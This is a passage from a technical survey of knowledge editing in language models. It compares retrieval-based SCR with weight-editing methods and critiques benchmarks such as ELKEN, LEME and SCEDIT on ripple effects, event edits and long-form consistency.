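AlphaEdit was the best of the weight-editing methods, and ROME, MEND and three others scored zero for portability. SCR's advantage is too large to be chance, even though the rounded scores suggest a test of only about 100 edits. Three of the five researchers had created SCR, but their results also show that weight editing does badly in this setting even without the comparison to SCR, since the model edited with AlphaEdit failed to state more than half of the edited facts.

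SCR still failed more than half of the portability questions. It retrieves only once and doesn't split the question, and the prompt published by He and colleagues tells the model to answer without explanation. These choices probably make it harder for the model to combine the new fact with others.

SCR's locality score matches the unedited model's, but the wording of many of its answers to unrelated questions still changed. After a sequence of edits, SCR left 46 percent of these answers unchanged, compared with 1.3 percent for AlphaEdit and 100 percent for GRACE.

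The main drawback of SCR is that it answers more slowly. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 edits, SCR took 1.67 seconds per question, compared with 0.83 for the model edited with AlphaEdit. With 1,000 edits, SCR took 1.75 seconds. Adding a fact to SCR's memory takes practically no time, while AlphaEdit needs about 14 seconds per edit. At these speeds, AlphaEdit would take less total time than SCR after about 17 questions per edit, though many of its answers would be wrong.

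Combining weight editing with retrieval didn't help. Ren and colleagues gave weight-edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same retrieval system. After 1,000 edits, SCR alone scored 46.3 on portability, while AlphaEdit with retrieval scored 29.5 and MEMIT with retrieval scored zero. The edited models had the new facts in their prompts, so the weight edits must have damaged their ability to use those facts.

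### Reasoning with several conflicting facts

A question in SCR's tests usually depends on one new fact. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, studied problems that need about four or five facts, some of which the model doesn't know or has wrong. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 problems of each of three types:

- Questions that chain together recent Wikidata facts, such as where the current British prime minister's spouse was born.
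- Programming tasks that require the correct use of particular library functions, some of which have changed since the model's training.
- Mathematics problems with several intermediate steps.

They first asked each model about every required fact ten times. If the right answer wasn't the most common one, they counted the fact as unknown and supplied it with the problem. They tested Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3 models with 1 to 11 billion parameters, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. For three of these models, the table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly with reasoning that agreed with every required fact, without and with the supplied facts.

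| Model | Wikidata questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

Feng and colleagues emphasize that supplying correct facts can make models worse, but when they simply added the facts to the prompt, the declines were small and within the margin of error. On the Wikidata questions, which most resemble ordinary knowledge edits, the Qwen and GPT models improved greatly, while the Llama models barely improved.

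To find where the reasoning failed, they checked each required fact in turn. Depending on the type of problem, 7.9 to 14.6 percent of facts were the first in their problem that the model's reasoning did not follow. Another 7.6 to 32.2 percent were lost after such an error. These averages include facts already in the models' memory, so they overstate how often models did not follow a supplied fact because it conflicted with that memory.

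On the programming tasks, o4-mini's reasoning agreed with all the required facts in 77.0 percent of cases, but it produced both such reasoning and a working program in only 40.6 percent, so nearly half of the attempts that used every fact failed. The likely reason is that the programs were hard to write, since GPT-4.1-mini failed at about the same rate without any supplied facts. On the Wikidata questions, models that used all the facts almost always got the answer right.

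Irrelevant updates were a serious problem for the small models. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen-3 (8B) fell from 77.7 to 51.5 percent on the Wikidata questions, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8. Retrieval is meant to keep irrelevant updates out of the prompt.

Newer models still have trouble when only some of the familiar facts have changed. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces a growing share of the entities in a document with fictitious ones and asks questions that require reasoning about the document. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell as the share rose toward half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. An edited world resembles the partly altered documents because only a few of its facts are unfamiliar.

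A model's memory helps when it agrees with the prompt. Detkov and colleagues found that models answered 36 to 71 percent of six-fact questions correctly when the prompt gave the true facts with real names, compared with 4 to 29 percent when the names were invented. When a text edit contradicts what the model learned, the model loses some of this help.

### Whether supplied text counts as editing

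Researchers disagree about whether a model with an updated prompt has been edited. Zhao and colleagues define the edited model as the original model combined with the text of the new fact. In "No More Model Editing!", He and colleagues present SCR as a replacement for model editing. Ren and colleagues list external memory as a type of knowledge editing, but treat SCR as a reference point outside weight editing rather than a direct competitor.

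The broader definition works well for measuring ripple effects because the tests depend only on answers. It also suits systems designed to keep their knowledge outside the weights, since the knowledge store is then as much a part of the model's knowledge as the weights are. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, which can reason over changed facts as soon as someone updates its store, without retraining.

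Anyone who controls the prompt can leave out the stored text and get the old answers back. A text edit is therefore easy to undo, but it is useless for removing dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights are public. It is also a poor way to make a model hold a belief under pressure, since prompted models often gave up false facts that models trained on synthetic documents kept. Neither limitation matters much for keeping a club's roster or a prime minister's name up to date.

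## Editing whole events

News usually describes an event, such as a player's transfer, rather than listing the triples that change as a result, like the player's league, coach, city and shirt number. An event edit gives the model the description, and the model has to work out the changes itself. Peng and colleagues see two advantages: nobody has to list the affected triples before each edit, and an event can also change expectations that no triple records, such as whether Inter Milan will sell more tickets. Their benchmark, ELKEN, tests both facts and expectations. It starts from an event and includes questions about all the entities directly involved, whereas each event description written by Liu and colleagues explains how one chosen fact could become true.

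### What an event edit should do

For an event e, Peng and colleagues define three sets of questions. F_e contains factual questions whose answers the event changes, T_e contains questions about trends it is likely to affect, and O_e contains questions it should leave alone. If f is the model before the edit, f_e the model afterwards and y_e the right answer after the event, the goal is

f_e(x) = y_e for every x in F_e or T_e

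f_e(x) = f(x) for every x in O_e

Reliability measures how often the model meets the first condition, and locality how often it meets the second. ELKEN reports question-level reliability, the share of questions answered correctly, and edit-level reliability, the share of events for which the model answers every dependent question correctly. Edit-level reliability is stricter because it gives no credit for a partial update, such as moving Messi to Inter Milan but leaving him with Inter Miami's coach.

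### How ELKEN decides which facts change

The researchers chose 16 types of event, including transfers, marriages, resignations and elections, and 81 common relations from Wikidata. For each type they wrote a template, such as "[Player A] transferred to [Club B]". Three of the researchers then listed the entities directly involved in the event. For a transfer, these are the player, the new club and the old club. They went through the relations for each entity and marked the facts that definitely change, and one researcher combined their lists.

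Here are the changes that the paper gives as examples for two of the templates:

| Event | Facts that get a new value | Facts that become "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Player A transfers to club B | A's club, league, coach, city of residence and country of residence | A's shirt number |
| A wins the latest election in country B | B's previous head of state; A's position, office, city of residence and city of work | The office of the former head of state |

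Some of these changes are likely but not certain. A footballer can live in a different city from his club, and the winner of an election might not move to the capital. The annotators' lists therefore serve as a deduction anchor, much like the hand-written rules in RippleEdits. Combining three lists makes it less likely that a changed fact is missing, but it can also add a fact that only one annotator thought would change.

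The researchers turned each template into an edit by filling it with well-known people and organizations from Wikidata, and removed impossible cases, such as the transfer of a dead player. GPT-3.5 rewrote each result as a short news item. The control questions are about the same entities but use relations not on the list, such as the player's birthplace, which makes them harder than questions about an unrelated subject.

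ELKEN has 1,515 events, 841 of which come with factual questions. Only 3,142 of the 6,449 factual questions are about facts that should change, or about 3.7 for each of those 841 events. The other 3,307 are controls. (These two counts follow the paper's table of statistics; its text swaps them.) Another 10,150 questions concern trends, including 2,293 controls.

The training and test sets contain different types of event. A method trained on elections and divorces, for example, is tested on transfers and marriages.

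### How separate errors add up

Peng and colleagues got their best factual results by placing the correct event in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then answered 73.5 percent of the factual questions correctly, but it got every factual question right for only 39.0 percent of events.

Independent errors would account for most of this drop. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.735 gets three out of three right with probability 0.735³ ≈ 0.40, and four out of four with probability 0.735⁴ ≈ 0.29. The table compares these predictions with the results, in percentages, for all six models, each with the event in its prompt.

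| Model | Questions right | Predicted for three questions | Predicted for four questions | Events with every question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 49.9 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| TULU 2 (7B) | 63.8 | 26.0 | 16.6 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 26.8 | 17.3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.1 | 25.1 | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 29.2 | 39.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.6 | 28.2 | 18.5 | 24.3 |

The comparison is rough because the number of questions varies between events, and events with only one or two questions raise the last column. Still, the low edit-level scores can be explained without assuming that the models have special difficulty with whole events. These models are also old. A newer model that answered 95 percent of questions correctly would do far better, but if its errors were independent, it would still miss at least one question in about 19 percent of events with four questions.

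TULU 2 and GPT-3.5 answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but TULU 2 got 50% more events completely right, so GPT-3.5's errors must be spread over more events. This is probably partly because GPT-3.5 failed most questions that need a linking fact, such as which league a club plays in, and one wrong answer is enough to keep an event from being completely right.

The other methods did worse than putting the right event in the prompt. When a retriever looked up the event, GPT-4 answered 64.7 or 68.7 percent of questions correctly, depending on the retriever. SERAC answered 31.4 percent correctly. Its classifier was right only 69.1 percent of the time on factual questions, so SERAC probably answered many questions without using the edit. Three smaller models fine-tuned on the event texts answered between 2.3 and 4.7 percent correctly.

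Even with the right event in its prompt, GPT-4 gave the same answer as before to only 56.9 percent of the control questions. Some of the other answers may have changed only in wording, since the test requires an exact match.

### Answers that become "unknown"

An event can make an old answer wrong without supplying a new one, as Messi's transfer does for the question of who captains Inter Miami. In belief revision, removing a belief without replacing it is called contraction, and the rules of *ChainEdit* cannot do it.

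ELKEN's test set has 797 factual questions whose correct answer is "unknown" and 1,374 with a named answer. The table shows the percentage of each type that the models answered correctly when the prompt included the event.

| Model | Right answer is "unknown" | Right answer is a name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28.2 | 63.9 |
| TULU 2 (7B) | 44.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 60.0 |
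| GPT-4 | 63.6 | 79.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.0 | 73.2 |

Five of the six models did worse on the "unknown" questions, by 16 to 36 percentage points. GPT-J, the only model not trained to follow instructions, did worst. Peng and colleagues suggest that such training helps models discard outdated facts.

Part of that difference has a simpler explanation. The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" if they didn't know, and a model trained on instructions is more likely to comply. It can then score a point by answering "unknown" without inferring that the event made the old answer obsolete. GPT-3.5, for example, did best on the "unknown" questions and worst on those with a named answer, as one would expect from a model that answers "unknown" too readily.

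The benchmark also doesn't check whether a model had learned the old fact. Peng and colleagues reason that because the events are invented, a correct answer must come from the edit. That works for new names, but a model that never learned a player's shirt number could answer "unknown" both before and after the edit. A better test would use only questions that the unedited model answers with the old fact.

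### Linking facts that the models knew but did not use

ELKEN includes 393 questions marked as needing background knowledge, such as the fact that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. Peng and colleagues asked the models for these linking facts separately and compared the results with the models' answers to the questions.

| Model | Recalled the linking fact | Right on questions that need it | Right on other questions |
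|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 43.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| TULU 2 (7B) | 73.3 | 59.9 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 49.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.2 | 23.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4 | 95.7 | 62.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 84.5 | 52.7 | 70.5 |

GPT-4 recalled 95.7 percent of the linking facts but correctly answered only 62.0 percent of the questions that depend on them. So in at least 33.7 percent of cases (95.7 − 62.0), it recalled the linking fact but still answered the question incorrectly. For GPT-3.5, this happened in at least 59 percent of cases.

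Peng and colleagues conclude that the models failed to identify how far an event's effects extend when this took more than one step of reasoning. The prompt probably made this worse, because it asked for a single noun and so the models couldn't write out the intermediate step. Models combine facts much less well when they can't do that. A reasoning model that works through the steps before answering might do considerably better.

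The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Each model's overall score should be the average of the last two columns, weighted by the number of questions in each group, but no single pair of weights works for all six models. The researchers may have used a different set of questions or a separate run for this analysis.

### Questions about likely trends

The trend questions ask what an event makes more likely, for example whether Inter Milan's ticket revenue will rise, fall or stay about the same after Messi arrives. These trends are not strictly ripple effects, because a famous signing doesn't logically require higher revenue. Annotators were told to count a trend as correct if its probability was above 50 percent.

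GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and answers, along with 674 more events on subjects such as health, energy and fashion. In a sample of 100 questions, about 85 percent of its answers were right. Hired annotators then checked the whole test set twice, and the researchers dropped any question whose answer the annotators disagreed on or marked wrong.

With the event in its prompt, GPT-4 answered 89.3 percent of the trend questions correctly and got all of them right for 66.4 percent of events. Both scores are higher than on the factual questions, but many of the trend questions seem easy to guess. After fine-tuning on the event texts, Mistral 7B answered only 4.1 percent of the factual questions correctly and didn't change its answer to any of the trend controls, so it had apparently learned very little from the training. It still chose the right trend 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent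 for random guessing among three options. The researchers also told GPT-3.5 to write control questions whose answer was always "no significant change", which gives a trained method an easy pattern to learn.

In a second version of the test, the models wrote free answers and GPT-4 graded them from 1 to 5. GPT-4's own answers got full marks 73.0 percent of the time, the best result of any model. Its grades on 120 answers agreed fairly well with one author's (rank correlation 0.74) but were somewhat more generous. For comprehensiveness, GPT-4 gave full marks to 76.8 percent of its own answers and 22.7 percent of GPT-3.5's. Some of that difference may reflect a preference for its own style.

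### Weight edits on ELKEN

Peng and colleagues left out ROME and similar methods because they need a triple to edit. Ren and colleagues later tested these methods by having GPT-4o split each event into triples. They dropped the trend questions, since things other than the event can affect a trend, and counted scores on the factual questions as portability.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after one event and after a long sequence of events. SCR stands for Selective Contextual Reasoning, a retrieval system.

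| Method | One event: affected facts | One event: unrelated facts | Sequence: affected facts | Sequence: unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.1 | 56.7 | 7.1 | 56.7 |
| ROME | 17.4 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 18.5 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.6 | 40.6 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| WISE | 4.7 | 33.5 | 6.0 | 47.9 |
| GRACE | 6.4 | 54.6 | 6.4 | 54.6 |
| SCR | 43.6 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 50.9 |

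After a single event, the model edited with RECT (a variant of ROME), the best of the weight-editing methods, got fewer than one in five affected facts right and lost more than half of its correct answers to unrelated questions. After a sequence of events, the model could no longer answer anything when edited with ROME or RECT. With AlphaEdit, it still worked but had lost about two thirds of its correct answers to unrelated questions. Results were similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which got 12.2 percent of affected facts right after the sequence with AlphaEdit and 53.0 percent with SCR.

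On Llama-3.1, SCR scored higher with many events in its memory than with one, although a larger memory should make retrieval harder. The same happened on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but by only about two points. The difference on Llama-3.1 is hard to explain, so differences of up to ten points in this table may not mean much.

Ren and colleagues' portability scores don't support their claim that AlphaEdit does well on single facts and deteriorates significantly on events. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 14.2 after the sequence of events from ELKEN and only 8.6 after the sequence of single facts from ZsRE. But editing events did more damage to unrelated knowledge. AlphaEdit lost about 65 percent of the correct answers to unrelated questions on ELKEN and about 41 percent on ZsRE.

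### Whether splitting the events explains the gap

The comparison is confounded because the methods that edit weights received triples from GPT-4o, while SCR and GRACE received the original event text. Any information lost in splitting events into triples could lower only the weight-editing methods' scores.

The instructions given to GPT-4o show how this can happen. One worked example uses the sentence "Paul Wight founded NexGen Technologies in Bergen, appointing Martin Allen as CEO." The example's output has one triple for the founder and one for the chief executive, but none that mentions Bergen. An editor working from these triples can't teach a model where the company is. In another example, Serena Williams's retirement becomes "Serena Williams retires from professional tennis". That triple adds a statement about her retirement but doesn't target the stored fact about her occupation.

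Splitting an event also produces several edits with the same subject, which interfere with each other in methods such as ROME. *HyperPatch* (2026) argues that binary triples break the connection between the parts of an event, allowing a system to chain together facts that each look right but don't belong together. It proposes storing each event as a single record that links all its participants.

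Even so, the splitting probably doesn't explain most of the gap. On ZsRE, where every method received the same single facts, SCR's portability was 37.9 points higher than AlphaEdit's on the same model. On ELKEN, the gap was 38.8 points. If lost information were the main problem, the gap would likely be much wider for events. The fine-tuning results of Peng and colleagues also suggest that splitting isn't the main cause, because those models trained on the complete event texts and still answered fewer than 5 percent of the factual questions correctly.

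GRACE received the whole event text and did no better than the unedited model, but this is limited evidence about the confound because GRACE doesn't put that text in the prompt. It stores internal states and applies them when a question closely resembles the edit, and on ZsRE it failed even on rephrasings. A direct test of the confound would give SCR the same triples as AlphaEdit and measure how far its score falls.

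### Training on plausible future events

A newer benchmark gives more favorable results for putting events into the weights. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) object to invented edits that contradict well-established knowledge. For instance, if an edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, it is unclear whether the country can still compete in European football. For 38 percent of MQuAKE's false facts, the subject and the original answer appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles, so a model has probably seen a lot of text that conflicts with the edit.

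Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, instead describes 41 fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a World Cup, a typhoon and the floods it causes. Few of these facts replace anything a model has learned. Language models generated the events, and people checked them for consistency and corrected about 35 percent of the entities. The questions ask about single facts, chains averaging about three facts, and consequences that the event data do not state.

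Zheng and colleagues also propose a training method, SYNAPSE. The model being edited first trains on news articles that GPT-4.1 writes about each event. GPT-4.1 then writes questions with a good and a bad answer to each, and further training makes the good answers more likely than the bad ones. The bad answers include outdated facts, made-up facts and needless refusals. For questions with no known answer, the model learns to abstain.

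After inserting 542 facts, they compared SYNAPSE with methods that put facts in the prompt:

| Model | Facts in the prompt | SYNAPSE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 73.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.7 | 79.1 |

The prompted models answered 90.9 percent of the single-fact questions correctly, but only 32.7 percent of the questions about consequences. SYNAPSE did worse on the single-fact questions, often getting exact numbers such as wind speeds wrong, but much better on the questions about consequences. Adding ten retrieved facts to its prompt largely fixed the problem with numbers, and this combination worked better than either approach alone. By contrast, adding retrieval to models edited with ROME or MEMIT had not repaired them.

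Part of SYNAPSE's advantage comes from its models answering more often. The prompted models declined to answer 44 percent of the questions about consequences, while SYNAPSE trained its models not to refuse when they had the relevant facts. It also trained them on other questions about the consequences of the same events. The comparison would be fairer if the prompts explicitly allowed informed guesses.

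Training only on events lowered LLaMA's accuracy on unanswerable questions about the future from 81.0 to 69.0 percent, but accuracy was 83.3 percent when the researchers mixed in general training data. They also tested SYNAPSE on 100 false facts from the remastered MQuAKE. It correctly answered 77 percent of the test questions about changed facts and 52 percent of those about unchanged facts, so there is no evidence here that it solved the problem of side effects.

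### Cascading updates in a knowledge graph

The same problem arises in databases of facts. If someone records Messi's transfer in a knowledge graph but leaves his old league in place, the graph contradicts itself. *Risk-Controlled Event-Driven Cascading Updates for Knowledge Graph Consistency Restoration* (Ni, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the other entries that an event makes outdated. The system changes the graph, not the weights of a language model.

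Ni and colleagues score candidate updates using the structure of the graph and a description of the event, supplemented with background knowledge by a language model. An editor can't tell from the scores alone where to stop, so they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed error rate. The set is usually guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

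A separate guarantee for each update would not be enough. If an event requires five updates and the system finds each independently with probability 0.9, it finds all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Edit-level reliability on ELKEN is lowered for the same reason. Ni and colleagues therefore seek a guarantee for the whole cascade that accounts for how updates several steps away depend on earlier ones.

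A simple guarantee of this kind works as follows:

1. Collect past events for which all the required updates are known.
2. For each one, note the lowest score that the system gave to any required update.
3. Sort these lowest scores and choose a threshold near the bottom. With 99 past events and α = 0.1, it is the tenth-lowest score.
4. For a new event, keep every candidate that scores at or above the threshold.

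If U is the set of required updates and C the set of candidates kept, then

P(U ⊆ C) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the new event comes from the same source as the past ones, which makes its lowest score equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. A system calibrated on transfers would have no such guarantee for elections. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over events, so the system could miss updates more often for some types of event than for others.

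The formula also doesn't limit how many wrong updates C contains. A system could satisfy it by keeping every candidate, which would be useless for repairing a graph. For this reason, *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to knowledge-graph question answering, also reports the average size of the answer set. In a cascade, every unnecessary candidate that an editor accepts becomes a side effect.

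Ni and colleagues tested their system on two new datasets of real-world events that each require coordinated updates over several steps. They describe the system as a strong baseline with calibrated confidence estimates. Because they built both datasets themselves, other groups will need to test the approach to show how well it works on other graphs.

An updated graph affects a language model's answers only if the updates reach the model. A retrieval system could read them from the graph when a question arrives, or an editor could write them into the model's weights as a batch, as with the triples that ChainEdit generates. Weight edits could still fail or damage other facts, even if the updates are reliable.

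## Long texts after one fact is changed

Most tests of an edit ask for only a name or a short phrase, so the answer ends before any contradiction can appear. An article about Messi would mention his club, league, coach and city within a few sentences. If a model has been edited so that he plays for Inter Milan, it can generate the correct club in the first sentence and still have him living in Miami by the third.

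A model can also pass a short test for the wrong reason. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests plain and negated edits with plain and negated questions. If an edit makes English someone's mother tongue, the model should not also answer "English" when asked what that person's mother tongue is not. The paper concludes that most of the measured success of locate-then-edit methods comes from shortcuts. A model that has only learned to associate a subject with a word can pass a one-word test, but it has learned little that it can use when writing a whole article.

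### Pairs of related articles

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, introduced a test called LEME, in which the model writes two articles from separate prompts after each edit. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the first prompt asks for an article about the tower, including its city, country, location and architect. The second asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park next to the tower, including its city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The researchers chose each second subject from Wikidata for its many links to the edited subject and the old answer. An edited model might put the tower in Rome in the first article but list it as a landmark near a Paris park in the second, so that the articles contradict each other even though each is consistent on its own.

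Raters score the articles on five measures, each from 1 to 7:

- Edit consistency is high if the first article treats the new fact as true and the second does not contradict it.
- Factual consistency is high if most of the old facts, leaving aside the edited one, still hold.
- Internal consistency is high if the articles contradict neither themselves nor each other.
- Topicality is high if each article stays on its subject.
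- Naturalness is high if the text reads as though a person wrote it.

The first two measures can conflict. In the instructions for raters, an article that places the Champ de Mars in Rome is an example of both good edit consistency and bad factual consistency, because the park was in Paris before the edit. Under the same instructions, an article that puts the tower in Italy also loses marks, because the old facts place it in France. LEME therefore counts some ripple effects as errors. It also has no deduction anchor to specify whether the park moved with the tower. Rosati and colleagues accept that such "factual drift" is sometimes desirable.

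### What the raters agreed on

Computer science students rated articles for 12 CounterFact edits. Each edit had three articles, one written by the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat, one by the same model after a ROME edit, and one by the researchers as if the edit were true. The researchers' articles scored highest. The ROME articles scored nearly as high on edit consistency, internal consistency and topicality, but lower than the unedited model's articles on most other measures.

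The students agreed moderately on edit consistency, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their agreement was near chance on whether the two articles contradicted each other (0.01) and lowest on internal consistency (−0.02), the measure that most needs a long text.

To score more articles, Rosati and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a larger set and trained a smaller model on ratings from GPT-4 and the students. This model's ratings matched people's well on edit consistency (0.78) but poorly on internal consistency (0.12). A second method worked better. Annotators marked whether an article supported, contradicted or did not address a single claim, such as the year the tower was completed. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well (0.65), and a classifier trained on their labels was right 85 percent of the time.

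### How the editing methods did

The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly useful for comparing the measures. The table shows automatic ratings for Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 CounterFact edits, next to the short-answer success rate for the same model and dataset.

| Method | Short-answer success | Edit consistency, first article | Edit consistency, second article | Factual consistency, first article | Agreement between articles | Naturalness |
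|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 31% | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| IKE | 22% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| MEND | 49% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| ROME | 97% | 5.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| MEMIT | 98% | 5.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

MEND passed about half of the short tests, yet its articles hardly differed from the unedited model's. Fine-tuning passed fewer than a third but had the highest edit consistency, partly because it repeated the new answer throughout its articles. After one fine-tuning edit, the model called the British politician Tony Benn a "Bostonian" whose parents were "Boston and Boston".

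ROME and MEMIT reliably put the new fact in the first article, but much less of it appeared in the second, and both methods lost many old facts. Some old facts had to change to fit the edit, but that explains only part of the loss. Articles that the researchers wrote themselves, also treating the edit as true, kept more of the old facts than ROME's did, though the writers had a list of those facts to consult.

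GPT-4 with the edit in its prompt wrote the second articles that were most consistent with the new fact. Across all the datasets, these articles scored 5.1 for edit consistency, compared with 3.7 for the best edited Llama model. But a second article only has to avoid contradicting the new fact, so it can score well without mentioning that fact. That may be why the unedited GPT-J scored 3.3 on second articles and only 1.1 on first ones.

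Rosati and colleagues also read 200 of the lowest-rated samples and found several kinds of failure:

- A MEMIT edit made Nintendo the creator of the iPod, and the next sentence of the article credited Apple.
- After another MEMIT edit, the French writer Paul Guimard became a Russian-born cosplayer born in 1985. In the second article, he was still a writer and a friend of the feminist author Benoîte Groult, who was born in 1920.
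- An edit that moved Milan to Japan produced an article that gradually turned into one about Tokyo.
- An edit that moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland also made her teacher Polish.
- GPT-4 called an edit about a Florida river incorrect in one article and presented it as a recent clarification in the other.

Unedited models also make things up, so some contradictions don't come from the edit. Telling the edit's damage from ordinary error requires a comparison with articles from the unedited model. With the edit in the prompt, Llama described Guimard and Groult as cousins in one article and as husband and wife in the other, but on average its pairs of articles agreed with each other as well as the unedited model's did.

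### Why the long and short scores barely agree

Across edits, the rank correlation of edit consistency was only 0.10 with short-answer success and 0.17 with portability and locality. Factual and internal consistency were almost unrelated to any short-answer measure, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.05.

Noise could explain the low correlations for internal consistency, since raters disagreed about it and most scores were near the maximum. It's a weaker explanation for edit consistency, which people and the automatic rater judged similarly. The short scores also have problems. With IKE, Llama answered 22 percent of the original CounterFact questions correctly but 79 percent of the rephrased ones, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring. Short scores are therefore a poor guide to long texts, but probably not as poor as the low correlations suggest.

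LEME tests only one related article per edit and makes no repeated edits, so it can't show how far a change spreads or what happens as edits accumulate. Some newer work doesn't test for contradictions. *AnyEdit++* (2026), a method for editing long passages, scores its output by similarity to a reference answer, using BLEU (which counts shared word sequences) and BERTScore (which compares meaning). A text that contradicts itself once can still score well on these measures if most of it matches the reference.

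### Instructions that depend on an edited fact

In *SCEDIT*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ask edited models how to do something. The models answer with what the paper calls a script, a procedure of up to nine short steps. One question is how a traveler from China can get to the Eiffel Tower. Before the edit, the script includes buying a ticket to Paris, applying for a Schengen visa, booking a hotel in Paris and flying to France. If the edit places the tower in Rome, the ticket, the hotel and the destination country should change, but the visa step should stay because Italy is also in the Schengen area.

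The benchmark has 1,830 false edits from CounterFact and 1,762 real changes recorded between January 2021 and February 2023. It tests each edit at two levels. The token-level test takes a script written for the old fact, cuts it off just before the old answer ("Buy a flight ticket to"), and checks whether the model now assigns "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". It also uses a matching script about the Louvre, which the edit did not move, to check that "Paris" remains more probable there. In the text-level test, the model writes its own script, and GPT-4o rates it from 1 to 7 on whether the steps can be carried out, fit the new fact (coherence), avoid contradictions (consistency) and answer the whole question.

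These are the results for Llama 3 8B on the false edits:

| Method | New answer preferred, simple prompt | New answer preferred, script | Neighboring facts kept, script | Steps can be carried out | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.3% | 9.2% | 92.5% | 6.74 | 2.48 | 6.86 |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 98.8% | 8.4% | 2.94 | 2.97 | 6.17 |
| ROME | 99.95% | 90.2% | 75.7% | 6.41 | 4.32 | 6.57 |
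| MEMIT | 98.6% | 58.9% | 92.1% | 6.54 | 3.67 | 6.70 |
| Fact in the prompt | 92.3% | 77.0% | 56.5% | 6.36 | 4.35 | 6.05 |

MEMIT succeeded on nearly every simple prompt but on only 59 percent of the scripts, even though the new answer was the same in both tests. Fine-tuning scored almost perfectly at the token level, but the fine-tuned model wrote useless scripts, such as one that just repeated "English".

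The correlation between the token-level script score and coherence was only 0.17, and success on the simple prompt predicted nothing useful about the scripts. For example, after a ROME edit changed the mother tongue of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English, the model did well on the token-level measures but wrote a script about Arabic. The token-level test compares only English with Dutch, so it did not detect the error.

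The text-level ratings can also miss inconsistencies. GPT-4o is instructed to give a script full marks for consistency unless both the old and the new answer appear in it. A script that says to buy a ticket to Rome and then fly to France would get 7 out of 7, because "France" is neither answer. The coherence rating works in much the same way, with a fixed score of 3 for scripts that mention neither answer. ScEdit therefore measures whether the new answer replaces the old one in a longer text, but not whether the steps that depend on it also change. Three human raters also disagreed about consistency, with an alpha of −0.09.

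Li and colleagues also tested larger models on 100 of the edits, with the new fact in the prompt. Adding worked examples of edited scripts raised coherence from 4.55 to 5.44 for GPT-4o, from 4.84 to 5.69 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 3.65 to 6.06 for Claude 3.5. Claude had often resisted the false facts, so the examples may have helped it mainly by making clear that it should write as if they were true.

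### Changing a fact inside a story

A story can contain an edited fact even if no one has edited the model. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, change a fact partway through a story and test whether models notice. They call the result a continuity error, the most general kind of plot hole. If F is the set of propositions that are true in a story, a proposition φ in F is a continuity error when the others imply that it is false:

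F \ {φ} ⟹ ¬φ

A fuller version also includes what readers believe about the real world, unless the story gives them a reason to set those beliefs aside. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters know his last word. The film never states that nobody can hear a man who dies alone, but viewers assume it.

The definition treats both sides of a contradiction alike, so the benchmark, FlawedFictions, uses the first act as its deduction anchor.

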